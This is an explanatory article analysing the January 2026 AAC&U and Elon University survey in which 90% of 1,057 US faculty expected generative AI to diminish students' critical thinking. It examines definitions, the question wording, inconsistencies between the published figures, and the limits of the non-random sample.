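# The January 2026 faculty survey on AI and students' critical thinking

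## Who ran the survey and what its terms mean

In January 2026 the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) and Elon University published a survey of 1,057 US faculty members about generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot that produces text, code or images on request. In the survey report, *The AI Challenge*, Watson and Rainie found that 95% of these faculty members expected generative AI to make students over-reliant on it, and 90% expected it to diminish students' critical thinking.

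Both figures are forecasts. Respondents to the questionnaire for Elon University and AAC&U's *The AI Challenge* predicted how far the tools "may impact students in the future", and nobody tested any students. The respondents teach, mostly in classes of 40 or fewer, so they have some evidence from reading essays and noticing who can talk about an essay afterwards. But they can't see how the same students would have done without ChatGPT. If essays have got worse since 2022, the cause may be AI or something else that changed over the same years.

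The question was about what faculty expected, which is slightly different from what they feared. Press coverage tends to blur this difference. Going by AAC&U's list of news stories, Barron's was still describing the 95% figure in October 2026 as the share of faculty who "fear" over-reliance.

### The two organisations and their earlier survey

AAC&U is a membership organisation that began in 1915 as the Association of American Colleges. Its members include public and private two-year and four-year colleges, state systems and some institutions abroad. It promotes liberal education, meaning broad study that aims to develop habits of reasoning as much as knowledge of one field. Elon, a private university in central North Carolina, took part in the survey through its Imagining the Digital Future Center, which it funds and runs. The centre studies how digital change affects people.

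C. Edward Watson, the first author, is AAC&U's vice president for digital innovation and used to direct the teaching centre at the University of Georgia. Lee Rainie directs the Elon centre and previously led internet and technology research at the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, for 24 years. AAC&U promotes liberal education, so it has some stake in the message that critical thinking needs defending. But neither author was campaigning against AI. Watson's most recent book is a guide called *Teaching with AI*, and in Elon University's press release, *Elon/AAC&U national survey*, Watson said the findings "do not call for abandoning AI".

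Watson and Rainie had already asked 337 college presidents, provosts, deans and other leaders many of the same questions between 4 November and 7 December 2024, for *Leading Through Disruption*. Among these leaders, 92% expected over-reliance, close to the faculty's 95%. But 45% thought AI's effect on their institutions over the next five years would be more positive than negative, and 17% thought the opposite, so some leaders expected both over-reliance and an overall benefit.

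The leaders' list of possible effects had no item on critical thinking, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the faculty's 90%. On over-reliance, the small difference between 92% and 95% is not evidence of a trend, because the two surveys went to different kinds of people.

### Critical thinking

Watson and Rainie never define critical thinking, so each respondent had to decide what it meant. The closest thing to a definition is in the foreword, where AAC&U's president, Lynn Pasquerella, writes of "habits of mind such as critical analysis, reflection, persistence, and judgment".

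AAC&U has its own definition of critical thinking, in a scoring guide that predates the survey. The guide is one of the VALUE (Valid Assessment of Learning in Undergraduate Education) rubrics, which teams of faculty from colleges across the country wrote. According to AAC&U's *VALUE Rubrics* page, colleges apply the rubrics to students' real assignments as an alternative to standardised tests. The rubrics are for judging how well an institution's students are learning, and AAC&U advises against using them to grade individuals.

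AAC&U's *Critical Thinking VALUE Rubric* defines critical thinking as "a habit of mind", that of looking into a subject thoroughly before reaching a view on it. That means examining the evidence, the assumptions and the alternatives first. Scorers rate a piece of work from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, and give a zero to work that falls short of a 1.

| Dimension | Work that earns a 1 | Work that earns a 4 |
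|---|---|---|
| Explanation of issues | States the problem without clarifying it | Describes the problem fully, with everything a reader needs to understand it |
| Evidence | Takes information from sources without interpreting it, and expert views as fact | Interprets and evaluates sources closely, and questions the experts thoroughly |
| Influence of context and assumptions | Shows the beginnings of an awareness of assumptions | Analyses the writer's own and other people's assumptions methodically |
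| Student's position | Takes a simplistic, obvious position | Takes an imaginative position, admits its limits and draws in other views |
| Conclusions and related outcomes | Ties conclusions only loosely to the information | Draws logical conclusions that weigh evidence and perspectives in order of priority |

The evidence row is the easiest to connect with AI. A student who copies a chatbot's account of a topic into an essay without questioning it belongs at level 1 on that row, as does a student who copies an encyclopedia's account the same way.

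Scorers, however, see only the finished work. If a chatbot writes the whole essay and includes rival views and sensible caveats, the essay might well earn a 3 or a 4 even though the student explored nothing. AAC&U partly anticipates this problem. For anyone who wants to see the process, such as how a student weighed sources left out of the essay, it suggests assignments in which students reflect on their own work.

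Other definitions may differ from AAC&U's less than their number suggests. The philosopher David Hitchcock, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry, mentions a list of 17 definitions and treats them as versions of one idea, careful thinking directed to a goal. This excludes jumping at the first answer that comes to mind, and also routinely applying an algorithm, even when the answer is correct. The best-known attempt at agreement is described in *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990). Facione led 46 experts through six rounds of questions for the American Philosophical Association, and they settled on six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation (checking and correcting one's own reasoning).

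Most faculty who answered the survey probably understood critical thinking in roughly this way. The missing definition is more of a problem for telling whether they meant a skill or a habit.

### Skill and habit

A skill is something a student can do, whereas a habit is something the student does without a teacher asking for it. The Center for Assessment (2021), an American nonprofit that works on educational testing, gives the example of a person who can judge whether a piece of information is true but doesn't bother to. Hitchcock makes the same distinction, noting that someone who habitually jumps to conclusions won't think critically, whatever their abilities.

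Facione's experts thought that people who have critical thinking skills but don't use them are very unlikely to count as good critical thinkers. They disagreed about whether the inclination to use these skills is part of what "critical thinking" means or only a trait of good critical thinkers. About two-thirds thought it was part of the meaning, and positions became more entrenched as the debate went on.

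This old dispute affects how to interpret the 90%. The survey item reads "Diminish critical thinking skills", while AAC&U's own rubric describes critical thinking as a habit. A professor who ticked "a lot" might have meant that students will lose the ability to analyze an argument, or that they will keep the ability but stop using it because answers are always so easy to get.

A loss of skill and a loss of habit are different predictions, and testing them takes different evidence. A test that gives students a dubious article and tells them to find what is wrong with it mainly measures skill, because students who have been told to be critical don't need the habit. A student could do well on that test and still paste an unchecked answer into an assignment the same evening. To detect the loss of a habit, a researcher would have to watch what students do when nobody has told them to be critical,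 which is harder to arrange.

"Diminish" is also ambiguous. It could mean that students will end up worse at critical thinking than when they arrived at college, or that they will improve, but less than they would have without AI. The second reading seems more natural for people in the middle of their education, but it depends on how much critical thinking colleges were teaching in the first place. In *We Have Never Taught Critical Thinking*, an opinion piece replying to the 90% figure, Soundar-Shah and Kestigian (2026) argue that colleges were teaching little of it. In their view, most faculty teach their subject and hope that critical thinking develops as a by-product. They cite research, done well before ChatGPT, in which at least 45% of students were not measurably better at thinking critically, reasoning through complex problems or writing after two years of college.

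Their argument doesn't refute the forecast. They accept that students have picked up some of these skills through the effort of researching, drafting and revising, but think AI is now removing that effort. If they are right, AI puts at risk a gain in skills that was modest and mostly accidental.

### Cognitive offloading and over-reliance

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid. Examples include writing a shopping list, using a calculator, and storing phone numbers in a phone instead of memorizing them. The term does not imply that doing so is bad. For example, an economist who lets software do the arithmetic has more attention left to judge whether the model makes sense.

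Over-reliance is a critical term for using AI so much, or checking its output so little, that one's own skill or judgment suffers. Heavy use alone doesn't meet this definition. A student who consults a chatbot every day, argues with its answers and understands the material better by the end of term is not over-reliant. But a student may well be over-reliant after using one only twice a term, if those uses were for the two essays meant to teach the course's main method.

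The survey doesn't define this term either, and some respondents may have meant only "a great deal of use". The stronger sense of the term includes harm to a student's judgment, so for respondents who meant that, this forecast overlaps heavily with the one about critical thinking. The 95% and 90% results are therefore not fully independent.

### Work done with AI and ability without it

A driver who moves to a new city and uses satellite navigation for every trip may arrive on time and take few wrong turns. Six months of successful trips don't show whether the driver could get home if the phone battery died. The driver may have learned the layout of the city along the way, or may have learned only to follow instructions.

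Coursework raises the same problem. An essay or program that a student produces with AI shows what the student and the software can do together. Finding out what the student has learned requires an unaided test, meaning one that students sit without AI. Homework can improve while exam results get worse, but both can improve if the AI explained something the student had failed to grasp from the textbook.

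The ability to think critically without AI probably still matters, because a person who works with AI has to decide whether to believe what it produces, and that decision takes critical thinking. For some other tasks, unaided ability surely no longer matters much, because the software, like the calculator, will nearly always be there, and employers will pay for what people can do with it. Many of the surveyed faculty seem to agree about critical thinking. When Watson and Rainie asked which human skills colleges should cultivate as AI spreads, the most common theme by far was that critical thinking would become more important.

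### How large is an effect?

Ninety percent is the share of teachers who expect a decline. It doesn't show how large a decline they expect, since respondents could choose only among "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all". Researchers who test students need a more exact measure. Because each study has its own test and scoring, they usually convert their results to a common scale whose unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average.

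The effect size is then the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the SD:

effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ SD

If students in an ordinary class average 70 points on an exam, with an SD of 10, and students who had some extra help average 72, the difference is 2 points, or 0.2 SD. A gain of 0.2 SD would move the median student in the ordinary class from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, which means overtaking about eight people in a class of 100. A loss of 0.2 SD would move the same student down to about the 42nd percentile, and a gain of 0.5 SD would move the student up to about the 69th.

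The percentile shift depends on where a student starts. Scores bunch in the middle of the bell curve and thin out towards the ends, so the same 0.2 SD moves a student at the 90th percentile only to about the 93rd. The SD also depends on who is in the group. In a selective course where scores vary less and the SD is 5 points instead of 10, the same 2-point difference is 0.4 SD, although the students have learned no more.

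Small effects are also hard to detect. A researcher needs roughly 390 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 SD at the usual significance level. A trial with 30 students in each group could easily miss a difference that small.

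## What the 1,057 faculty members answered

The 95% and the 90% come from one question, which asked how much generative AI might affect each of nine aspects of students' academic lives "in the future", without saying how far ahead. Watson and Rainie added the "a lot" and "some" answers together to get these headline percentages. Their published topline document lists every question with the percentage who chose each answer, so readers can see "a lot" and "some" separately.

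### Nine forecasts about students

| Possible effect of generative AI | A lot | Some | A lot or some | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students develop an over-reliance on it | 76% | 19% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| Increases concerns about academic integrity | 76% | 18% | 94% | 3% | 1% |
| Diminishes critical thinking skills | 66% | 24% | 90% | 6% | 2% |
| Decreases attention spans | 62% | 21% | 83% | 10% | 3% |
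| Widens digital inequities | 58% | 23% | 81% | 7% | 2% |
| Enhances and customises learning | 24% | 37% | 61% | 14% | 18% |
| Improves research skills | 14% | 27% | 41% | 18% | 35% |
| Increases ability to write clearly and persuasively | 15% | 25% | 40% | 16% | 42% |
| Increases creativity | 10% | 17% | 27% | 22% | 48% |

Two-thirds of the faculty expected AI to diminish students' critical thinking a lot, so most of the 90% who expected any decline expected a large one. A larger share, 76%, expected a lot of over-reliance on AI. At least roughly a tenth of respondents therefore expected heavy over-reliance but a milder effect on critical thinking.

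On academic integrity, respondents predicted how concerned people will be, and concern about cheating could rise even if cheating doesn't. About one in ten respondents gave no answer on digital inequities, which are gaps between students in access to technology and the skill to use it. Only about 2% gave no answer on critical thinking. The difference may be because professors rarely see which students pay for a better chatbot.

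Faculty were much less confident about benefits. Customised learning was the only benefit that a majority expected, and only 24% expected a lot of it. For research skills, writing and creativity, the most common answer was "not at all", which could mean either no change or a loss. At least half of all respondents must have expected both weaker critical thinking and better customised learning, since 90% expected the first and 61% expected the second.

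When asked about the next five years, 56% of respondents said they would not offer any self-paced, personalised instruction built on generative AI. Only 9% had ever made a custom chatbot for a class. Faculty may expect students to get personalised instruction without their involvement, for example by asking ChatGPT to go over a lecture again.

### Forecasts that could go either way

The question about learning outcomes, meaning what students know and can do by the end of a course or degree, is the most useful for an overall judgement. Watson and Rainie asked respondents to consider both the positives and the negatives, and to say whether outcomes at their own institution would get better, get worse or stay much the same over the next five years. Sixty-two percent expected worse outcomes and 27% expected better ones. The pessimists also had stronger views. Of all respondents, 38% chose "a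 great deal for the worse" and 8% chose "a great deal for the better".

That is a clear majority, but well below 90%. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of the faculty expected AI to diminish critical thinking but did not predict worse learning outcomes overall. At least about one in six expected weaker critical thinking but better outcomes. They might think students will learn more chemistry or history with AI as a tutor but get less practice at reasoning, or they might expect only a small decline in critical thinking.

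Five other questions also had a good and a bad direction:

| Subject of the forecast | Better or more positive | Mixed or neutral | Worse or more negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student learning outcomes | 27% | 7% | 62% | 6% |
| Students' lives overall | 19% | 19% | 54% | 9% |
| Students' future careers | 20% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Jobs for students in the respondent's discipline | 25% | 28% | 47% | not offered |
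| Integrity and value of degrees | 8% | 18% | 74% | not offered |
| Role of colleges in society | 13% | 48% | 39% | not offered |

Faculty were most pessimistic about the value of degrees. Arts and humanities professors were more worried about careers than most, with 66% expecting harm. Engineering professors were about as worried as everyone else, at 48%, though Watson and Rainie put them among those with the greatest fears.

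Rainie told Elon News Network (2026), the university's student news organisation, that it was "striking" how much more negative the faculty were than the college leaders polled a year earlier. Of the leaders, 45% expected AI to do more good than harm for their institutions, while only 19% of the faculty expected it to do more good than harm for students' lives. Some of this gap may come from the difference between the questions, since an institution can benefit from a technology that harms its students.

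About 86% of faculty also thought AI was likely or extremely likely to affect the work of people who teach in higher education, and 79% expected it to have at least some effect on their department's usual way of teaching. Neither question distinguished good effects from bad ones, so these answers don't show whether faculty welcomed or dreaded the change.

### Reports of what had already happened

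These answers are predictions, not descriptions of students as they were in November 2025. The Center Square, a news wire service, incorrectly reported that 9 in 10 students "have diminished critical thinking skills" because of generative AI. The 9 in 10 were faculty members who predicted that generative AI would have this effect.

Watson and Rainie asked about AI's effects so far, but not its effect on critical thinking. Their closest question was about the quality of students' research. 48% said AI had made it worse, 20% said better and 31% said neither. So fewer than half of the faculty said AI had already damaged a skill that depends heavily on judging evidence. The survey didn't define "research", which could mean anything from finding five sources for an essay to running a laboratory project.

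The faculty members were more positive about AI's effect on their own research: 27% said it had improved, 6% said it had got worse and 65% saw no difference. Vanity may partly explain this, but so may experience, since someone who has worked in a field for twenty years is better placed than a second-year student to spot an invented reference.

Of the faculty surveyed, 57% said cheating had increased a lot on their campus since AI tools became widely available, and 21% said it had increased a little. Another 5% thought it had not changed, and 18% said they did not know. Few professors can observe a whole campus, so the 78% who reported a rise were probably drawing on their own classes, colleagues' stories and the news.

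A third of the faculty (33%) had dealt with a lot of academic integrity cases involving generative AI, and another 40% had dealt with a few, so 73% had some direct experience. These are the most concrete answers in the survey because they concern professors' own courses, though a "case" might be anything from a formal hearing to a conversation after class.

The number of cases also depends on how well faculty can recognise AI-written work. Two-thirds (66%) rated themselves as very or somewhat effective at it, but only 46% said the same of their colleagues, so some are presumably overconfident. Only 31% used AI detection tools, and 55% thought such tools were not very or not at all effective. One respondent quoted by Watson and Rainie wrote that the administration would not pursue cases because nobody could prove that a student had used AI. Another gives a zero and asks the student to redo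 the work. With detection this uncertain, professors will have missed some cheating and suspected some honest students, and it's hard to say which mistake is more common.

Of the faculty surveyed, 76% estimated that at least 60% of undergraduates at their institution used AI for coursework. But 62% said that the spring 2025 graduates were poorly prepared to understand and use AI tools, and 71% said they were poorly prepared to understand the ethical issues.

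### Faculty's own use, rules and teaching

Twenty-six percent of respondents never used generative AI for any purpose, personal or professional, while 31% used it at least once a day. The rest used it several times a week (20%) or no more than once a week (23%). Non-users made up 40% of respondents in the arts and humanities and 28% in the social sciences.

At least 86% of the faculty who used AI expected it to diminish students' critical thinking. Watson and Rainie did not publish separate forecasts for users and non-users, but this minimum can be calculated from the totals. Of all respondents, 90% expected a decline and 26% never used AI. Even if every non-user expected a decline, the other 64 percentage points would have to come from the 74% who used it. By the same arithmetic, more than half of the users expected a large decline.

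Using AI now and then is different from building it into a course. Almost a third of respondents (32%) chose not to use it for teaching and learning at all. The most common uses were for course design, and even there no use reached half of the faculty:

- 47% had used it to develop or revise traditional assignments.
- 46% had used it to find or develop course materials.
- 45% had used it for assignments that require students to use the tools and assess them.
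- 43% had used it to prepare lectures and presentations.
- 19% had used it to give feedback on student work, and 11% to grade it.

The third use on this list, having students find the errors in a chatbot's answer, bears most directly on critical thinking because it makes students practise the skill that AI supposedly threatens. One respondent similarly generated bad writing samples and code for students to fix.

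When faculty had used AI in their teaching, they mostly reported that it helped or made no difference. For example, 31% said it had improved the quality of their assignments, and 2% said the opposite. Opinion was more evenly divided on their ability to test and assess students, which 16% said had improved and 13% said had got worse, while 49% said they did not use AI for this.

When asked what stood in the way of adopting AI in their department's courses, 92% of faculty members named concern about diminished learning outcomes, including 69% who said it was "a lot" of a challenge. More than 80% named their colleagues' unfamiliarity with the tools or resistance to them. Most (68%) also said their institution was not very or not at all prepared to help faculty teach effectively with AI.

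Most professors (87%) had created guidelines on how their students should and should not use AI, while 48% said their institution had written guidelines and 35% said their department had. Rainie described this period to Elon News Network as a "very experimental kind of wild west phase", in which professors are learning what the tools are good for at the same time as their students.

AI literacy, which means knowing what the tools can do, where they fail and how to use them responsibly, was also largely up to individual teachers. While 69% addressed it somewhere in their instruction, only 13% said that their institution had made it a required learning outcome. The 69% could include both professors who ran a four-week unit and those who warned students once about made-up references. Most faculty (79%) said it was very necessary to address hallucinations, the false statements that AI tools produce,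 in their own classes. They disagreed more about AI literacy as a goal, which 49% considered very or extremely important and 13% called irrelevant to their students' success.

### Five student uses that might be cheating

Watson and Rainie described five ways in which a student might use AI and asked whether each was legitimate "in terms of academic integrity".

| What the student does | Legitimate | Cheating | Not sure |
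|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorms and refines project ideas with AI, then adopts them | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Improves finished work with AI, for example by checking facts, fixing citations and adjusting the structure | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Writes a draft, gives AI the draft and the grading rubric, asks how to get an A and makes the edits it recommends | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Asks AI for a detailed outline and follows it to write the paper | 29% | 52% | 18% |
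| Has AI write the first draft, then edits it | 11% | 76% | 13% |

Three-quarters of the faculty considered it cheating for a student to start from an AI-written draft, even if the student then edited it for accuracy. The faculty were much more divided over using AI for an outline or for feedback based on a rubric. In both cases the student writes the paper but gets the argument, or the ways to fix it, from AI.

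Because 87% of these professors set their own rules, a student taking five courses could easily find that asking AI for an outline is allowed in one course and counts as misconduct in another. That makes it harder for students to develop consistent habits of using the tools well.

Some uses of AI that most respondents did not consider cheating might still weaken students' thinking. Most accepted using AI for fact-checking, but deciding whether a claim is true is central to critical thinking, and a student who always leaves that to a chatbot gets no practice at it. Most also accepted using AI to come up with ideas. A student could therefore follow every rule these faculty would write and still leave much of the reasoning to AI, so strict enforcement alone would not prevent the decline they expect.

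Faculty applied a different standard to some of their own work. Half thought it legitimate for a professor to have AI draft a syllabus and then refine it, but only 11% accepted the same procedure for a student's paper. The difference is defensible, because a syllabus isn't meant to show what the professor has learned. They were strict about work that is supposed to show a professor's own judgement, with 71% calling it cheating to grade essays with AI and 82% saying the same of having AI write portions of a journal article.

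### What respondents wrote in their own words

Watson and Rainie let respondents name up to three skills or traits in the open question about human skills. Critical thinking was the most common theme. Respondents wrote about scepticism, verification, reasoning, judgement and discernment, and many argued that people without these skills would use AI in ways that spread misinformation and made them intellectually passive.

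A related worry was that AI was already undermining the abilities critical thinking depends on, such as deep reading, sustained attention and independent analysis. One respondent wrote, "Doing hard stuff is what makes you learn." Some respondents included writing among these abilities because they regarded it as a way of working out what one thinks. This is more specific than any of the multiple-choice answers because it suggests how the damage might happen. If students work out their views by drafting essays, a student who skips the drafting may never form a view.

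Others were more hopeful. One thought AI would be helpful if it supplemented learning rather than replaced it, and that students had to learn to use discretion about what they see in it. Another expected growth and innovation that would be "all good for education".

Watson and Rainie chose which comments to print and did not publish a count of the themes, so the written answers can't show how many people held each view. Professors who named critical thinking as increasingly important also didn't necessarily expect it to decline. A professor might name it because graduates will spend their working lives checking what AI produces, and be quite confident that colleges can teach them to do so.

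### Where the published figures disagree

The survey's results appeared in several documents, including the topline, the full report, a press release and AAC&U and Elon University's slide deck, *How college faculty assess the present and future of higher education* (2025). A few of the numbers differ between documents.

| Result | Topline | Figure given elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "A lot" of over-reliance | 76% | 75% in the report, press release and slides |
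| AI will widen digital inequities | 81% | 81% in the report's text, but 91% in its chart and in the slides |
| Cheating has increased "a lot" | 57% | 58% on one slide, 57% on another |
| Institution not prepared to help non-faculty staff use AI | 57% | 67% in the press release |
| Institution not prepared to use AI in its operations, such as recruitment and fundraising | 45% | 55% in the report's text |

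The one-point differences are probably due to rounding, but the ten-point ones look like mistakes. On digital inequities, the topline's 58% for "a lot" and 23% for "some" add up to 81%, so that is the figure to use. Likewise, the topline's detailed answers on staff and on operations add up to 57% and 45%.

In the introduction to the full report, Elon's president, Connie Book, writes that "two-thirds" of faculty believe AI will diminish students' critical thinking, while the figure given elsewhere is 90%. Book counted only the 66% who answered "a lot" and left out the 24% who answered "some". She counted concerns about academic integrity the same way, giving "more than three-quarters" when the full total is 94%.

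The chart of forecasts in the full report leaves out that integrity item. In the text beside the chart, Watson and Rainie write that most faculty do not expect AI to increase student productivity, but the topline contains no question about productivity. Elsewhere they say that few faculty use AI to prepare lectures, although 43% said they did so at least a little.

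## What the sample and the wording allow one to conclude

Watson and Rainie call their survey "non-scientific" and warn that its results are "not generalizable for the entire population of college faculty members". The 90% therefore describes the 1,057 people who answered. The figure for all American faculty could be different, depending on how those who answered differ from those who didn't. The meaning of the 90% also depends on how the question was worded.

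### The mailing lists and the respondents

Watson and Rainie say the respondents came from a combination of AAC&U's and Elon's mailing lists. They don't explain how people got onto the lists, but presumably many had attended a conference or signed up for a newsletter. This could bias the results in either direction. Professors who follow AAC&U probably care more than most about liberal education, so they may also worry more about critical thinking. But AAC&U also runs an institute on AI and teaching, with Watson as its founding director, and anyone who joined the lists that way is probably keener on AI than the average professor.

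The invitation went out on 29 October 2025. Watson and Rainie don't say how many people were invited, so nobody else can work out the response rate. They also don't mention weighting, the practice of counting some answers more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, for instance in its mix of disciplines. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires researchers to state explicitly when their data are unweighted. This version dates from June 2026, after the survey came out, so it serves here only as a comparison. The survey does well against it in other ways, because the exact questions, the dates, the sponsors and a general warning about the limits are all public.

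Of the respondents, 39% were full professors, 22% associate professors, 10% assistant professors and 26% non-tenured instructors, including adjuncts and lecturers. By discipline, 37% taught arts and humanities; 18% social sciences; 11% physical sciences, mathematics or computer science; 8% biology, agriculture or natural resources; and 13% education, business or communications. These shares add up to 87%, and the list has no line for engineering or health, although Watson and Rainie give a figure for engineering professors elsewhere in their report.

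The sample is diverse in discipline, job title and size of school, as Watson and Rainie say. For example, 22% of respondents taught at schools with fewer than 3,000 full-time students and 39% at schools with more than 10,000. But a diverse sample can still greatly overrepresent one kind of professor.

### Why the usual margin of error does not apply

News stories about polls often give a margin of error, and it is easy to calculate one for the 90%. For a random sample of 1,057 faculty members, the usual 95% margin would be:

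1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,057) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

If the sample were random, the true figure for all faculty would probably lie between about 88% and 92%.

However, the formula only accounts for luck in drawing the sample. It assumes that every faculty member had a known chance of selection. In this survey, a professor on neither mailing list had no chance of being selected. For those on a list, the chance depended on noticing the email and caring enough about AI to open it, and nobody can calculate it. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, calls the probability of taking part in such samples "unknown (and unknowable)".

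In an AAPOR conference talk, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quoted the association's view that a margin of sampling error for "an opt-in or self-identified sample is misleading". The AAPOR code lets researchers report a measure of precision for a non-probability sample only if they describe the underlying statistical model in detail and explain how they checked its assumptions. Watson and Rainie didn't build such a model and rightly didn't report a margin.

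Ten times as many respondents from the same lists would have reduced the calculated margin of error to about 0.6 points, but would not have reduced any bias in who was on the lists or who chose to answer.

### The faculty who did not answer

Nonresponse bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. Its effect on the 90% depends on two numbers: the response rate, r, and the share of non-respondents who expect AI to diminish critical thinking, q. The share among everyone invited is then:

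population share = r × 90% + (1 − r) × q

The response rate is unknown, as is the share of nonrespondents who expected a decline. Suppose, as an illustration, that 2% of those invited answered and that 60% of the others expected a decline. AAC&U and Elon would then have invited about 52,850 people. The roughly 951 respondents who expected a decline, together with about 31,076 nonrespondents, would make up about 61% of everyone invited, compared with 90% of respondents.

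The next table gives the result for other made-up values.

| Response rate | If 60% of non-respondents expect a decline | If 75% do | If 85% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 75% | 85% |
| 10% | 63% | 77% | 86% |
| 30% | 69% | 80% | 87% |

When the response rate is very low, the figure for everyone invited depends almost entirely on the people who didn't respond. At a response rate of 2%, the 90% found among respondents contributes less than two percentage points to that figure.

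The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) suggest that pollsters should routinely report a total margin of error, which would cover problems such as nonresponse as well as random sampling error. In this survey, with a 2% response rate and no assumptions about the non-respondents, the true share expecting a decline could be anywhere from 1.8%, if no non-respondents expected one, to 99.8%, if they all did. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires some outside information about the people who didn't answer.

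Professors without strong opinions about AI were presumably the most likely to delete the email. The respondents included many who never used generative AI and many who used it every day. If the missing professors were more lukewarm, more of them would have answered "some" or "not much", so the true figure is probably lower than 90%, and the 66% who answered "a lot" may be even more inflated. A true figure as low as 61% seems unlikely, though, because in a larger survey by the College Board, the American nonprofit that runs the SAT, at least 84% of faculty agreed that AI makes students less likely to develop critical thinking skills.

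### The large share of humanities professors

Readers might be more concerned that 37% of respondents taught arts and humanities. These professors assign a lot of essays, which ChatGPT can write, and many of them never use generative AI. If they are more pessimistic than their colleagues and the sample has too many of them, the 90% figure will be too high.

The effect turns out to be small. Watson and Rainie didn't publish the critical thinking answers by discipline, but suppose that 93% of the humanities professors expected a decline. To get a total of 90%, the figure for everyone else must have been about 88%:

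(90% − 0.37 × 93%) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 88.2%

Now suppose that the humanities should have made up only 20% of the sample:

0.20 × 93% + 0.80 × 88.2% ≈ 89.2%

The correction lowers the total by less than one point. Even if every humanities professor had expected a decline, about 84% of the other respondents would have to have expected one too, and the same correction would lower the total only to about 87%. When nine in ten respondents agree, a group this large can't differ greatly from the rest.

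The mix of disciplines matters more for questions on which faculty disagreed. Among arts and humanities professors, 66% expected AI to harm their students' careers, compared with 49% of all respondents, which implies about 39% among everyone else. If arts and humanities professors made up only 20% of the sample, the overall figure would fall from 49% to about 44%.

Rank could also affect the 90% figure more than discipline does. Adjuncts teach a large share of American undergraduate courses, and mailing lists can easily miss them because many work part-time or move between colleges. If 80% of the non-tenured instructors in the sample expected a decline, about 94% of the other respondents would have to expect one too. If those instructors then made up 60% of the sample instead of 26%, the overall figure would fall from 90% to about 85%. These are also invented figures, and the instructors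 may just as well be more pessimistic than the tenured professors.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem than the mix of disciplines, since it could plausibly move the result by ten points or more, while correcting the mix would move it by one or two. It's also harder to fix, because weighting the humanities down to their proper share would help only if the humanities professors who answered think like those who didn't, and nobody knows whether they do.

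### What respondents could and could not answer

Even a perfect sample would have left some doubt about what the 90% means. The possible answers ran from "a lot" of decline to none at all, with no option for improvement. A professor who expected AI to improve critical thinking could only skip the item or choose "not at all", along with those who expected no change. Only 2% chose "not at all" and about as many skipped the item, so there can't have been many outright optimists among the respondents. The scale also had no good answer for professors with mixed expectations. A professor might think that AI will improve the thinking of strong students, who argue with it, and harm that of weak students, who copy from it. That professor could honestly answer "some" and would then count towards the 90%.

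The word "may" in the question makes the statement even easier to accept. Someone who thinks a decline is possible but not very likely could answer "some", and so could someone certain of a small decline. The question also doesn't specify how many students would have to be affected.

Adding "some" to "a lot" can hide large differences, as the over-reliance item shows. The combined figure of 95% for faculty is almost identical to the 92% for the college leaders in Watson and Rainie's earlier survey, but 76% of the faculty answered "a lot", compared with only 44% of the leaders.

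When asked to weigh the positives and negatives, 67% of these leaders expected AI to improve learning outcomes at their institution and 17% expected it to make them worse. At least 59% must therefore have expected both over-reliance and better learning. So more than 90% of a group can agree with a forecast of harm even when most of them think the technology will do more good than harm, at least when they are asked only about the harm.

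Among the faculty, 62% gave the pessimistic answer to that two-sided question. *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact* (Whitford, 2026) reports a similar result from a Harvard student newspaper's poll, although that poll asked about professors' current courses.

The 28-point gap between the 90% and the 62% doesn't isolate the effect of one-sided wording, because the two questions differ in other ways. One is about critical thinking and the other about everything students learn. One asks what AI "may" do at some unstated future time, while the other asks what is "most likely" at the respondent's own institution within five years. To isolate the effect of the wording, Watson and Rainie would have needed to ask a random half of respondents whether AI will make students' critical thinking better or worse, with "no change" as an option, and ask the other half the question they used.

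### Saying yes to everything

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, a political science article on agree/disagree questions, warns that it can inflate the share of people who appear to endorse a view.

Researchers can measure acquiescence by writing a statement in two opposite forms, such as "the law passed" and "the law did not pass", and giving each respondent one of them at random. If nobody agrees regardless of what the statement says, both versions should give the same estimate of how many people think the law passed. In surveys about political rumours, the two estimates have sometimes differed by 40 points.

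Professors may be less prone to acquiescence than the general public, either because of their education or because their work involves disagreeing with statements. But the evidence on education needs careful handling, because Hill and Roberts (2025) had to correct their study of acquiescence after finding that the survey company had entered −3105 as a real value for 14 respondents whose education data were missing.

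The faculty survey didn't offer "agree" and "disagree" as answers, so the research on acquiescence applies to it only loosely. Its scale is similar in one way, though, because respondents who choose "a lot", "some" or arguably even "not much" accept that there will be a decline.

The survey's other answers suggest that acquiescence was not a big factor. Increased creativity was on the same list of effects, with the same four possible answers, and only 27% of respondents chose "a lot" or "some" for it. So at most 27% can have chosen those answers for every item. Even if all of them did, about 86% of the other respondents (63 of the remaining 73 percentage points) expected a decline in critical thinking.

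A general dislike of AI could have influenced the answers more than a habit of saying yes. A professor who is angry about ChatGPT may choose "a lot" for every harm and "not at all" for every benefit, without thinking much about attention spans or critical thinking. One respondent's explanation for never using AI was "I have a brain and decades of training." Answers like this reflect how the professor feels about AI, perhaps more than what the professor would predict after considering each item separately. We can't tell from the published totals how many people answered this way.

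### From "may" to "is killing"

Elon University's press release worded the forecast more strongly than the questionnaire did. The questionnaire asked what AI "may" do, but the release reported that 90% of the faculty "said the use of GenAI will diminish students' critical thinking skills", although it also quotes Watson as warning that GenAI "may weaken critical thinking".

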